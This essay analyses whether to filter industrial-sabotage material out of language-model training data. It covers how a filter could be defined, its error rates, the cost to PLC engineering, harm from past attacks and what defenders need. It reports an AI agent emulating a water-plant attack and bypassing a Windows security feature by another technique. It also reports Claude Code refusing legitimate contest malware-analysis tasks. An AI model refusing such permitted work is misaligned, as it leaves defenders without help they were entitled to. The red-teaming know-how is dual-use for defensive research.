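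Protocol specifications describe how to form valid commands, including one that opens a circuit breaker. A skilled programmer can turn that description into code, as Industroyer's developers evidently did. A functional definition of attack material that included any instructions detailed enough to become code would therefore include the specifications, unless it also required the instructions to lead to disruption. Specifications would not meet that requirement because they explain how to open a breaker, but not whether or when to open it.

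The maintenance manual is a harder case because it does explain how to remove a protection. An interlock blocks a dangerous action, for example by preventing a mixer from starting while its lid is open. Technicians sometimes have to bypass one to test or repair a machine, and the manual tells them how. A saboteur could follow the same steps while the machine was running, so the steps alone don't distinguish the two uses. The better reason for keeping the manual is that technicians who improvise a bypass may get hurt, and a model trained without it might help them improvise.

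Filter designers must also decide whether advisories, catalogue entries and news stories about malware count as attack material. MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, maintains ATT&CK for ICS, a public catalogue of the techniques and software used against industrial systems. Its Industroyer entry, reproduced by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, gives the malware's targets and when attackers used it, and cites reports by Cherepanov and Dragos, but nobody could rebuild the malware from the entry. A history of Stuxnet might spend several thousand words on Natanz, centrifuges and Siemens controllers without giving a working method, yet a classifier that relied on such words would still flag it. Narrative reports are by far the most common kind of writing about these attacks.

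Detection rules, by contrast, are of little use to anyone except defenders, but a filter that strictly defines attack material by its origin would remove many of them. A rule identifies malware by looking for something distinctive, so it often contains a string or a few bytes copied from the malware itself. Such a filter would also remove government advisories that include these rules, as the one on CRASHOVERRIDE did.

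Sorting by intent classifies the first seven rows correctly, but only because people write all of those documents for legitimate reasons. It misclassifies the exploit module and the technical analysis, whose writers also meant to help, and these are among the documents that would be most useful to an attacker.

A workable rule would be based on function, with elements of the other two. The filter would remove code, or instructions nearly complete enough to become code, if the main effect on industrial equipment would be disruption or damage, regardless of the author's reasons or any small errors. It wouldn't remove a document just for containing ordinary operations such as reading values, changing settings, stopping a controller or loading a new program. The list of known malware would provide clear training examples, but the developer would need to match them with harmless code of the same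 length and style to avoid the newline problem.

Wylie's analysis of Triton suggests that experts can sometimes apply such a rule from the code alone. The malware installed hidden code in the safety controller that overrode the physical key meant to prevent reprogramming. Wylie sees no reasonable benign explanation for this function, so its presence is evidence that the code was written for an attack.

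FrostyGoop and much of Stuxnet have no such mark because they misuse normal functions. The rule would work fairly well for code that exploits a flaw in a controller but badly for code that misuses normal functions, which is also harder to stop with a patch.

### Why rare targets make errors costly

Even with a good definition, the classifier will make mistakes, and how much they matter depends heavily on how rare the target is. Three measures describe these mistakes. Recall is the share of targets that the classifier catches. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless documents that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are targets.

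Suppose a corpus has 1 billion documents, of which 10,000, or one in 100,000, are targets. A classifier with 99% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate would catch 9,900 targets, but it would also flag about 1 million other documents, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. For half of its flags to be correct, its false-positive rate would have to be about 0.001%, a hundred times lower.

A developer can do better by filtering in two steps. Suppose a first pass that uses little compute selects 1 million documents about industrial systems, including 9,500 of the targets. A second classifier, with 95% recall and a false-positive rate of 1%, then examines only these. It catches 9,025 targets and wrongly flags about 9,905 of the 990,500 harmless documents.

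| Illustrative result | One classifier | Two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Targets caught | 9,900 | 9,025 |
| Targets missed | 100 | 975 |
| Harmless documents removed | About 1,000,000 | About 9,905 |
| Precision | Just under 1% | About 48% |
| Overall recall | 99% | About 90% |

The second classifier makes mistakes ten times as often as the single one, but it examines so few harmless documents that the two-step filter removes about a hundredth as many of them. O'Brien and colleagues used the same arrangement in their biology filter, where adding a second-stage classifier to the keyword search cut the share of documents removed in the last phase of training from 9.36% to 4.96%. They deliberately erred towards removing too much, which is harder to defend for a target whose appeal is its small size.

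The result is sensitive to the number of targets. The malware programs, exploit modules, tools and substantial analyses in the public record add up to hundreds or perhaps a few thousand distinct items, so 10,000 target documents would have to include many copies. If the corpus held only 1,000 targets and everything else stayed the same, the two-step filter would still remove almost 10,000 harmless documents but would catch only about 900 targets, and its precision would fall to about 8%.

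The 9,905 documents lost from the billion would all concern industry, because the first pass has already excluded recipes, novels and most ordinary software. The classifier will mostly confuse attack material with the documents that resemble it, which are PLC engineering texts and defensive reports. Suppose that 50,000 of the million documents are of this kind and that 9,000 of the mistakes fall among them. The filter would then remove 18% of the texts most useful to control engineers and defenders, and about 0.1% of the other harmless industrial documents.

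A filter with 90% recall may leave far more than a tenth of the distinct information in the corpus when the same text appears in several versions. If an analysis exists in ten slightly different copies, and the filter has an independent 10% chance of missing each, at least one copy will survive about 65% of the time. Real errors are less independent than this because a classifier tends to treat similar texts alike. A developer can also find copies the filter missed by searching for near-copies of everything it caught.

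With a small target, people can check the filter's results. At five minutes each, reading the 18,930 documents flagged by the two-step filter would take one person about 39 weeks, while reading the million flagged by the single classifier would take about 40 years. Reviewers could keep most of the harmless documents in the smaller set from being removed, but they wouldn't find target documents the filter missed, and they would sometimes disagree, as Dragos and Nozomi did. Developers with much broader filters can't review their results this way, which is probably the best practical argument for choosing a narrow target.

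### What the lost engineering text is worth

Whether a developer should pay for that review depends on how much worse a model would perform without the harmless documents. The best available evidence comes from tests of how well models program PLCs.

Language models write PLC code fairly well. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 301 tasks in Structured Text, a programming language widely used for PLCs. The study ran each answer alongside a correct reference program and compared their outputs after every scan. GPT-5.5, the strongest model, passed 84% of the tasks, and the pass rate across all eight models was 75%. That combined rate fell from 87% when the reference program had 20 lines or fewer to 49% when it had more than 80. About one answer in ten compiled (the software accepted it as valid code) but then failed.

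These failures can be subtle. One program had to pass values along a row of four outputs, one place at a time. It updated them in the wrong order, so a new value reached all four at once. The outputs were wrong for two scans until a reset corrected them, so a test that checked only the final state would have missed the mistake. If the outputs had controlled a pump or a valve, those two scans might have caused harm. A model needs a good grasp of how controllers work to avoid such errors, and it has relatively little public text to learn from.

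Kersting, Rummel and Benndorf (2025), in *Vendor-Aware Industrial Agents*, explain the shortage. Manufacturers use different dialects of Structured Text, so a timer written for a Siemens controller won't compile for a Mitsubishi one. Companies also treat their control programs as trade secrets, and much of the documentation is proprietary. Sequential Function Charts, which describe a process as a series of steps, are even scarcer. *LLM4SFC* (2025) notes that public training corpora contain very few of them because most industrial charts are proprietary.

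Chen and colleagues built their benchmark from programs in existing collections and a wide search of GitHub, removing duplicates and programs that didn't run properly. Three repositories supplied more than half of the remaining tasks. The benchmark isn't a census of public PLC code, but this concentration suggests that a filter could do noticeable damage by wrongly removing one good repository, whereas losing one Python repository among many thousands would matter much less.

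Kersting and colleagues came closer to measuring how much missing documentation hinders models. They asked several models to write 100 programs for Mitsubishi controllers, with and without a system that retrieved relevant passages from manuals and other reference material. GPT-5's programs compiled 56% of the time without retrieval and 87% with it. The figures for the older GPT-4.1 were 38% and 73%. The retrieval system also gave the models fuller instructions about the dialect, so the manuals don't account for the whole difference. A program that compiles may also still control the machine incorrectly.

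Specialised knowledge seems to matter in other technical languages too. *DSL-Bench* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 18 specialised languages, including Structured Text. The choice of language accounted for 77% of the variation in how often the models wrote correct programs, and the choice of model for 8%. Models tended to do worse in languages that demand more specialised knowledge, although a correlation across 18 languages is weak evidence of a cause. The experiment also left out the leading closed models, and including them might have narrowed the differences between languages.

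None of these experiments removed documents before training, so they don't measure how much harm a particular filter would do. They do make it plausible that each lost document would hurt a model more in PLC work than in mainstream programming. The damage would probably be uneven. A filter would usually keep a program that runs a conveyor or fills a tank, because it looks nothing like malware. It would be much more likely to remove instructions for testing safety systems, or code that connects to a controller over a network, reads its memory or loads a new program.

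Existing benchmarks could easily miss this. Chen and colleagues tested control logic, so a model might keep its score on their tasks while becoming much worse at diagnosing a controller that has stopped responding. A developer would need separate tests of communication, diagnosis and maintenance, based on the kinds of documents the filter is most likely to remove by mistake.

Kersting and colleagues' results also suggest that a company could make up for a filtered model's lost engineering knowledge by giving it the relevant manuals at the time of use. This would work for engineers whose employers have the manuals and a system for searching them, but it would be less help to a technician who asks a general chatbot. An attacker could use the same method to supply the missing attack material, so the easier it is to repair the damage to engineering, the less protection the filter may provide.

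### Removing passages instead of whole documents

A filter could keep more useful text by removing only the dangerous passages. This suits documents such as Langner's paper on Stuxnet, where otherwise useful text includes techniques an imitator could reuse.

Experiments on filtering medical knowledge support the finer approach. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* compared removing whole documents with removing individual tokens (words or parts of words), aiming to keep medical knowledge out of models while preserving knowledge of biology. For the same loss of medical ability, removing tokens did less harm to biology. Short stretches of unwanted text often appear in otherwise harmless documents, and a filter that works on whole documents has to discard everything around them.

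But medical text is easier to recognise than text about industrial sabotage. A word such as "catheter" is a good clue to medical text, but an engineer and an attacker may both write about tripping a breaker or overriding a safety controller. Context helps, and the researchers' classifier used the words on both sides of each token because "virus" can refer to a disease or a computer program. Their best classifier's labels still differed from the reference labels on 11% of tokens. When they added more labelling errors, filtering became much less effective. They could compensate by removing more text, but in industrial material this would also remove more ordinary engineering knowledge.

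Passage filters can also miss a danger that is spread across a document. One paragraph might describe how a controller reports readings to its operator, another how a valve relieves pressure, and a third how long a machine tolerates excess pressure. Each is ordinary engineering, but an author could arrange them into a plan for damaging the machine while the operator sees nothing wrong. A classifier would have to process the whole document to detect the plan, and deleting any one paragraph might not remove the danger.

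Code poses a similar problem. Wylie labels the whole of one Pipedream component as industrial malware because its attack plug-ins rely on shared code. If a filter deletes only the plug-ins, the model still learns from the shared code how to communicate with the controllers, which an engineer might also want to know. The plug-ins' names and the surrounding comments may still describe what they did, and a capable model might be able to write replacements.

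How much to remove therefore depends on the document. For malware source code and exploit modules, removing whole files is safer, because the remainder would rarely be valuable enough to justify the risk of leaving such clues. For technical analyses, a developer could remove code excerpts and detailed attack sequences and keep the rest. Most of Cherepanov's report on Industroyer would then remain in the corpus, including the explanation of how its modules could operate equipment at other substations. That explanation helps grid operators understand the threat, but it would also be the most useful part for someone designing a successor.

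## How much physical harm industrial attacks have caused and could cause

A filter that removes some useful engineering text is worth having only if the attacks it might prevent are serious. Severity can mean three things. Observed harm is what attacks have done so far. Possible harm at one site is the worst an attacker could do to a particular plant, given its process and safeguards. Multi-site harm is the total harm from attacking many plants at once. It can exceed the sum of the harm from separate attacks because the plants may depend on each other or compete for the same engineers and spare parts.

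For the town with the water tank, observed harm might be an afternoon of low pressure, and possible harm might be contaminated drinking water. Multi-site harm might be thirty towns losing their pumps on the same day and all calling the same contractor.

Observed harm has been modest, so the case for filtering depends mostly on the other two quantities, for which the evidence is much thinner.

### Attacks that needed little or no specialised malware

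Specialised malware has broken centrifuges at Natanz, blacked out part of Kyiv for an hour, shut down a Saudi petrochemical plant and helped cut off heating in Ukraine. Attackers have done comparable harm with simpler methods.

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity distributors for up to six hours. They had spent months inside the companies' networks before opening circuit breakers through the operators' own control software. They also erased computers and ruined some of the devices that connected the control centres to substations. Staff restored the power by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. A year later, Industroyer, malware designed to attack power grids, caused a shorter outage.

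Poland suffered a broader attack on 29 December 2025, during snow and low temperatures. According to CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026), by a national incident response team, the attackers reached at least 30 wind and solar farms and disabled the controllers that linked them to the grid operators. Many of the devices still had their factory passwords. The operators lost remote control of the farms, but the farms kept generating power. Even if all 30 had stopped, the Polish grid would have remained stable. The same attackers tried to wipe the computers at a plant that heats the homes of nearly half a million customers, but security software blocked them.

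The attackers got further at a smaller heat and power plant that serves about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces their route from a wind farm, through a grid operator's private mobile network, into the plant. They stopped several controllers there and locked staff out of them with a password. A steam turbine and the plant's process water treatment system shut down. The operators reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups, starting while the attackers were still in the network. No customer lost heat or power.

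The plant's managers first blamed the shutdown on contractors who were doing maintenance that day. CERT Polska investigated it as a possible attack only because it knew about the other attacks, and the analysis took more than three months. Less alert investigators might have recorded it as an engineering mistake. The public record therefore probably understates how often attackers disrupt industrial sites, although a large disaster would be much harder to overlook.

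Since at least March 2026, a group affiliated with Iran has been attacking PLCs in the United States that are reachable from the internet. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory issued with six other agencies, lists victims in local government, water and energy. The attackers used the manufacturers' ordinary programming software to connect to the PLCs. A few victims had their operations disrupted and lost money, but the agencies did not publish amounts.

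An update in July described a more dangerous attack at one site, where the attackers loaded a program that kept the normal control logic but overrode the instructions that held the process within safe limits. The FBI and its partners also found that changes to control programs had disabled critical shutdown and alarm logic, so equipment could enter an unsafe condition without warning operators. The advisory mentions no injuries, but these changes are the clearest sign since Triton that attackers are willing to interfere with the functions that protect people.

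Days later, on 26 and 27 July, attackers struck more than 30 water systems in Minnesota, according to Stengle and Tucker's *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant* (2026). In Braham, a city of about 1,700 people, they shut down the well and the treatment plant, and the city asked residents to use less water for a few hours. The plant was running again in 90 minutes, according to ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*, and the water tower usually holds enough for two days. Plymouth, with about 80,000 people, found compromised controllers at two water towers and 14 sewage pumping stations. Its crews switched to manual operation, and Stengle and Tucker report that water levels and quality did not change.

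Attacks elsewhere did more harm. The FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) covers reports from utilities in at least seven states, where attackers had changed the controllers' passwords and network addresses. The effects included flooding and a loss of pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, said the attacks had led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation.

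The number of places affected is uncertain. SC Media's *Over 100 US water utilities had cyberattacks in July, says CISA* cites earlier reports of attacks in 12 states. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) specifies that CISA counted over 100 internet-exposed systems that attackers targeted, so the count is weak evidence of how many stopped working. US intelligence agencies think Iran was probably behind the Minnesota attacks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026).

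Zorz (2026) reports in *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* that a British power plant was offline for four days in July. The government called the plant a "small-scale energy generator", and the outage did not noticeably affect the national supply. Bosch (2026) reports in *French Supermarket Cyberattack Exposes Potential Risks for U.S. Grocers* that, by mid-October, an attack had disrupted refrigeration at about 700 French supermarkets.

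None of these accounts reports a death or gives a total cost for the damage. Most of the known outages lasted between an hour and a few days. Most of the attackers relied on exposed devices, weak passwords and legitimate software, so removing Stuxnet analyses or exploit modules from a model's training data would have done little to stop them.

Survey data suggest that the incidents in the news are a small part of the total. The SANS Institute, a US cybersecurity training and research company, polled nearly 700 professionals for its 2026 survey. *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that 34% of organisations had at least one industrial incident in the past year, up from 22% a year earlier. The share reporting an effect on safety rose from 8% to 13%. However, an effect on safety could be anything from a disabled alarm to an injury, and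 organisations that have suffered an attack may be more willing to answer such a survey.

### The worst case at a single plant

Industrial accidents give a rough idea of how much harm is physically possible. The gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. A plant that holds enough toxic material close enough to a city can cause a disaster, whether a maintenance error or an attacker triggers it. But several of the Bhopal plant's safety systems were out of service when the leak began, and an attacker at a well-run plant would have to defeat working safety systems.

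*Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* (2020), by Cary and Cebul of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains why destructive attacks are difficult. The attacker has to push the process into a damaging state and also stop anyone from correcting it in time. Blanking the operators' screens hides the true readings but alerts the operators that something is wrong. Showing them false readings gains more time, but the attacker then has to anticipate their commands and make the display respond convincingly.

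Some safeguards have no network connection through which an attacker could disable them. One example is a mechanical relief valve, which opens when the pressure in a pipe gets too high. An attacker can choose a form of damage that the valve does not prevent, but that takes detailed knowledge of the plant.

To cause physical damage, an attacker must understand how the target plant works, which engineers call process comprehension. Bursting a pipeline, for example, requires knowing how much pressure it can bear, which pumps feed that section, how to command them and what protective equipment will intervene. Plants that make the same product may have different layouts and controllers, so the attacker has to learn much of this again for each target. Cary and Cebul found that past attackers had spent as long as seven months inside a target's network before acting. Even then, mistakes are common.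 A version of Havex, a program used mainly for spying, was reportedly discovered in 2014 because it triggered an emergency shutdown.

These barriers are higher at some sites than others. In 2026, attackers most easily reached small water utilities, where a successful attack usually causes low pressure, flooding or a boil-water notice. Attacks on refineries and chemical plants could do far more damage, but those sites generally have more protective equipment and more staff watching the process. This probably partly explains why attacks have caused little harm relative to their number. It is less reassuring when a capable group is willing to spend a year attacking a hazardous plant, as the attackers behind Triton evidently were.

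Cary and Cebul think those attackers could have caused physical damage if the bug had not exposed them. One near miss is too little evidence to estimate how often similar attempts would succeed.

### Many sites at once

Attackers can already disrupt dozens or hundreds of sites at once, as they did with the farms in Poland, the water systems in Minnesota and the supermarkets in France. Besides poor security, the first two cases both involved sites that were set up alike. CERT Polska says that the Polish energy industry often reuses the same accounts and passwords at several facilities, so one stolen password may open many of them. The FBI and EPA noticed that several American victims had similar network set-ups provided by outside contractors, and warned that an attacker who gets into one customer's system could do the same to others.

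Ten companies held 67% of the world market for factory automation in 2019, according to figures quoted by Cary and Cebul, so a flaw in a common controller could expose plants in many countries. Shared hardware makes it easier for attackers to take control of equipment, but differences between industrial processes still limit what they can do with it, as with Triton.

The largest published loss estimates concern electricity, because so much else depends on it. *Business Blackout* (2015), by the London insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies, models a hypothetical attack on the north-eastern United States. In the scenario, malware spreads undetected through the control rooms of power stations, finds 50 generators that it can control, and damages all of them. The resulting blackout affects 93 million people. Power returns to some areas within a day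 and to others after weeks. The estimated loss to the US economy is $243 billion, rising to more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version.

Those totals depend on the number of generators destroyed. Engineers at Idaho National Laboratory showed in 2007 that badly timed switching could wreck a generator, so the basic mechanism works. Nobody has shown that an attacker could do it to 50 machines at different power stations before their operators noticed. The estimate gives the cost of a successful attack but not its probability. The $243 billion scenario represents an expected loss of $243 million a year if the annual chance is one in a thousand, or $2.43 million if it is one in a hundred thousand. The historical record is too short to show which of these probabilities is more accurate.

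A long outage can also kill people without any explosion or toxic release. In February 2021 a winter storm left millions of Texans without power, many for days, and the state's health department attributed 246 deaths to the storm, most of them involving hypothermia. The storm itself caused some of these deaths, so the figure overstates the effect of the outage. The deaths still show why the timing of the Polish attack was so dangerous. If the heating had failed in late December and stayed off, the consequences would have been much worse than in June.

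The Polish case also gives a reason for scepticism, because the grid could have absorbed the loss of 30 wind and solar farms. Grid operators keep spare capacity to cover ordinary power station breakdowns. An attacker who wants a national blackout has to disable more capacity than that reserve covers, or disrupt the equipment that keeps the grid in balance. The number of compromised sites is therefore a poor guide to the damage unless one also knows how much the grid depended on them.

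### How long people can manage without the controls

Staff working by hand prevented much of the harm in Ukraine in 2015 and in Minnesota in 2026. Whether they can do so again depends on how long an attack lasts.

Muncaster reports that only 15% of respondents to the SANS survey said they were fully capable of sustaining critical operations in manual mode for more than 48 hours, and that 40% did not know whether they could. The OT Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, used the 15% figure in its November 2026 report *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* to argue for more investment in resilience, according to The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security* (2026). The other 85% would not necessarily stop after two days, since some could continue at reduced output. Some plants, such as a furniture factory, could also close for a week without endangering anyone.

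Many more organisations have a plan for operating during an attack than are sure it would work for long. In an earlier survey by the SANS Institute, 56% of organisations had a documented and rehearsed plan for running their industrial systems manually or at reduced capacity during an attack. A crew might well follow such a plan for one shift, but after several days the same few people would be short of sleep, supplies of fuel and chemicals would run low, and someone would still have to repair the controllers.

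The attack on Braham was a nuisance because the town's plant was down for only 90 minutes and its water tower held about two days' supply. If repairs had taken a week, the town would have run out of water unless the staff could run the well and the treatment plant by hand.

In its 2025 survey, the SANS Institute found that almost 20% of facilities needed more than a month to recover fully from an incident. The longest shutdown in the 2026 survey lasted a year. That year, 27% of all respondents could restore their most critical facility or system within the first day, compared with 46% of those that test their recovery plans at least once a year and include industrial systems in them. The second group may also be better run in other ways, so testing may not explain the whole gap.

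Recovery is slowest when an attack destroys hardware. The operators at the smaller Polish plant could reset their Siemens controllers, but the device the attackers had entered through never started again. A utility can replace a small controller fairly quickly, but manufacturers build large power transformers and generators to order, and a replacement can take a year or more. If an attack damaged many of them at once, buyers would compete for the same few factories. Loss estimates for large blackouts are so high mainly because of this delay.

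Skilled staff are another bottleneck. Muncaster reports that 68% of organisations would face delays or severe risk to their industrial security and incident response if they lost one or two key people. An attack on many sites at once would create the same shortage, because those people could not respond at every site.

### Which barriers AI lowers

Process comprehension is the barrier that AI seems most likely to lower. Some of it is general engineering, such as how a steam turbine behaves when it loses load. An assistant trained on the subject can explain this to someone who has never worked in a power station. The rest is specific to the site, but attackers can steal much of it. The FBI and its partners reported that attackers in the 2026 campaign copied control programs from their victims' PLCs before changing them. An untrained person would struggle to interpret such a program, but a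 model that can write and debug control code could help explain what each part does and which lines keep the process safe.

In 2020, Cary and Cebul expected machine learning to help advanced attackers but not unsophisticated ones. They mainly had in mind models trained on a plant's own operating records, which an attacker could use to rehearse an attack and fail less often. Only a skilled group could obtain those records and build such a model. Attackers don't have to train today's general-purpose models, so the forecast about unsophisticated attackers looks out of date. WaterISAC's *Joint Cybersecurity Advisory* (2026) relays a US government warning that attackers are already using AI-generated scripts against Siemens controllers.

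Differences between plants protect industry largely because studying each plant takes expert labour. AI may weaken that protection most against attacks on many sites. If an AI agent can do a month of that study in a few hours, a group that could once have prepared a single attack might prepare twenty. The group would still need a way into each network, and it might be unable to test any of the attacks on real equipment. This is an inference from how the work is done, and no known incident has yet shown it happening at scale.

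Physical safeguards do not weaken in the same way. A better-informed attacker still cannot send a command to a mechanical relief valve, drain a water tower instantly or prevent an electrician from closing a breaker by hand. Spare generating capacity also works regardless of who wrote the malware. AI might help an attacker find a sequence of actions that avoids these safeguards, but they still limit the damage from the opportunistic attacks that make up most recorded incidents.

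Most of AI's help with process comprehension would come from engineering knowledge, which a narrow filter is meant to leave in the training data.

### What developers count as severe

AI developers publish safety frameworks that set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and describe the safeguards that apply above them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest developers, collected the thresholds for cyberattacks as of February 2026 in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). The table summarizes four of them.

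| Developer | Capability or outcome that triggers the threshold | Any reference to the scale or type of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Helping a moderately skilled person find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation | None |
| Anthropic | Greatly enhancing or automating sophisticated, destructive cyberattacks | "Destructive" |
| Google DeepMind | Giving enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional harm | "Severe scale" |
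| Meta | Breaking into a well-protected corporate network automatically, exploiting critical unknown flaws before defenders can fix them, or enabling fraud on a large scale | Widespread economic damage, for fraud only |

None of these four thresholds mentions industrial equipment or physical injury. The Frontier Model Forum does recommend that developers begin by identifying the worst outcomes, and gives destructive attacks on critical infrastructure as an example. The two historical precedents it cites, NotPetya and the Morris Worm, both spread through ordinary computers.

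Several frameworks also test for the ability to defeat well-defended targets. This is a reasonable way to detect exceptional hacking skill, but the water utilities attacked in July 2026 had controllers exposed to the internet, so a model below such a threshold could still help someone flood a pumping station. Most frameworks assess how much a model helps people with little skill. They generally set no threshold for help to highly skilled, well-funded groups, although the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that these groups may be able to do the most harm. States or state-linked groups are the main suspects in most of the serious industrial attacks so far.

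OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. No known industrial attack has come close to either threshold. The Lloyd's scenario would meet the economic threshold, and a release on the scale of Bhopal would meet the one for deaths and injuries. Industrial attack material therefore qualifies for special treatment under this definition only because of disasters that no attacker has yet caused.

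## Who defends industrial systems and what they need from AI models

The worst industrial attacks are still hypothetical, so a filter is easier to justify if it does little harm to defenders. One reason to expect little harm is that few people specialise in OT security. But the United States alone has tens of thousands of sites that need defending, and most of them have no specialist.

### Few specialists, many sites

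There seems to be no reliable count of OT security specialists. Certificate counts are a poor substitute, because some people hold several certificates and many experienced plant engineers hold none. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano et al., 2025) describes these specialists as scarce because the work takes deep knowledge of both industrial equipment and cyberattacks, but it gives no number.

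Indirect evidence suggests that few people specialise in defending industrial systems. Most organisations in the SANS Institute's 2026 survey depended heavily on one or two key people, so few can have many other experts to rely on. Dragos's OT-CERT, a support network for industrial organisations short of security resources, has 1,600 members in 60 countries, though membership indicates a need for help more than expertise. As a rough guess, there are between several thousand and a few tens of thousands of specialists worldwide, compared with millions of people in cybersecurity as a whole.

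The number of sites is much better known. The United States has roughly 3,000 electric utilities and about 50,000 community water systems, more than half of which serve 500 people or fewer. Accenture, Dragos and SANS Institute (2026) report that more than 50,000 American water, wastewater, electricity and gas utilities, over 97% of the total, have less than $100 million in annual revenue. These figures don't include factories, ports or hospitals.

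If the United States had 10,000 specialists and all of them worked for these smaller utilities, each would still have five utilities to look after. In practice, many work for equipment makers, consultancies, refineries and large power companies, so a town's water operator may never meet one.

A filter would affect these people and places differently, depending on what they use a general-purpose model for. It would hurt those whose tasks require the model to have learned attack material.

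### What each defensive task requires

The table gives a rough judgement of what people need for the main defensive tasks. "Attack code" includes the exploit modules and malware that a narrow filter would remove. "Reports" means accounts of how past attacks happened, most of which the filter should keep.

| Task | Attack code | Reports | Who usually does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a rule to detect known malware | Needed | Helpful | Security vendors and government teams |
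| Spotting abnormal commands on a plant's network | Not needed | Helpful | Vendors and large operators |
| Analysing malware | Needed | Helpful | Vendors and government teams |
| Responding to an incident | Needed only if the attackers left some behind | Needed | Plant staff, contractors and response firms |
| Testing defences by imitating an attack | Often needed | Needed | Specialist testers |
| Training analysts and testers | Needed | Needed | Universities and training companies |
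| Training plant staff | Not needed | Needed | Employers and training companies |
| Writing secure PLC programs | Not needed | Occasionally helpful | Control engineers |

Defenders who work with attack code may not need a model trained on it. A malware analyst already has the sample and can give it to the model. General skill at reading compiled programs then matters more than knowledge of specific malware such as Triton. But older samples help analysts see what a new one has borrowed, as Industroyer2 borrowed from Industroyer. A model trained on filtered data would probably miss such a connection unless the analyst also supplied the older sample.

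Detection rules vary in the same way. Only someone who has a malicious file can write a rule that recognises it. Such rules would have missed much of the 2026 campaign against American controllers, because the intruders used legitimate software. To catch intruders like these, a defender has to know the plant's normal traffic and notice, for example, a laptop reprogramming a pump controller at three in the morning. This takes engineering knowledge and perhaps a few reports on how earlier intruders behaved.

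Incident response also relies mostly on knowledge of the plant. The operators of the smaller Polish plant recovered by reloading programs from backups. At the American site where attackers overrode the safety limits, an engineer could look for the change by comparing the running program with a trusted copy. A model that is good at interpreting control code could help with either task even if its training data contained no industrial exploits.

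Testing is the strongest reason for defenders to need AI models that know about attacks, because a realistic test has to do what an attacker would do. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes an example. In the summer of 2025, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to imitate attacks on a model water treatment plant. They gave it a set of ready-made tools and described the attack they wanted in ordinary language. The laboratory estimated that reconstructing the attack took three hours instead of several weeks.

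At one point, a tool for getting past a Windows security feature failed, and Claude used a different known technique instead. Knowledge of published attacks clearly helped. But the technique concerned Windows, so a filter that covered only industrial attack material would have left it in the training data. Many industrial attacks pass through ordinary office computers first, and the filter would make little difference to that part of a test. It would matter more once the tester reached the controllers.

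Plant staff mostly need accounts of past attacks. An operator who has heard how Stuxnet falsified the readings at Natanz has good reason to check a gauge by hand when the values on screen look suspiciously steady. Analysts and testers learning to reverse-engineer malware need real code to work with, and so do their teachers.

Secure PLC programming usually needs no attack material. The engineer who programs the town's water tank can use knowledge of tanks and pumps to make the controller reject a stop setting higher than the tank, or ignore a reading that rises faster than the pump could fill the tank. Both checks also protect against a faulty sensor or a mistyped number.

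### An AI agent in the Dragos contest

The best public evidence on how an AI agent handles industrial defence comes from a 48-hour contest that Dragos held in October 2025. More than 1,000 teams competed on 34 challenges, which included examining Windows logs, recorded industrial network traffic and suspicious programs. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues entered CAI, an open-source agent from their company, Alias Robotics, running mainly on the company's own language model for security work. The agent solved 32 challenges, briefly led between the seventh and eighth hours, and finished sixth. No team solved one of the two challenges it missed, and only the top three teams solved the other.

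The agent reached 10,000 points in 5.42 hours, only about ten minutes sooner than the quickest of the five teams that finished ahead of it overall, which took 5.59 hours. The agent's rate was 37% above the average for those five teams, but one of them took more than 20 hours, which pulled the average down.

Its final ranking is harder to interpret. The researchers stopped the agent after 24 hours, while the human teams continued for a second day. Two of the five teams above it had the same score as the agent before deductions for hints, but the agent took every available hint. It also had human assistants, who fetched the challenges, submitted its answers, gave it some guidance and occasionally brought in other models.

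Nearly two thirds of the agent's points came from forensics and challenges involving recorded network traffic. Analysts use much the same skills on an office network, although the industrial challenges also required knowledge of protocols such as Modbus. Some challenges needed even less industrial knowledge. In one worth 400 points, the answer was stored as readable text in a suspicious program, and the agent found it with a simple text search.

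This suggests that a model could do much of a defender's work without having learned industrial attack code. The contest can't confirm this, because it did not compare a model trained on such code with an otherwise identical one trained without it. Someone planning an attack can also use skill in reading industrial traffic and reverse-engineering programs, so the results do not favour defenders alone.

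Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also tried some of the challenges with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.5. It refused several malware analysis tasks even when told they were for a contest. The researchers were comparing their own product with a rival's, and newer models may behave differently. Still, the result shows how a filter could hinder defenders less than refusal training does. A filtered model would still help an analyst read a malware sample, though with less background knowledge, while a model that refuses would be no help.

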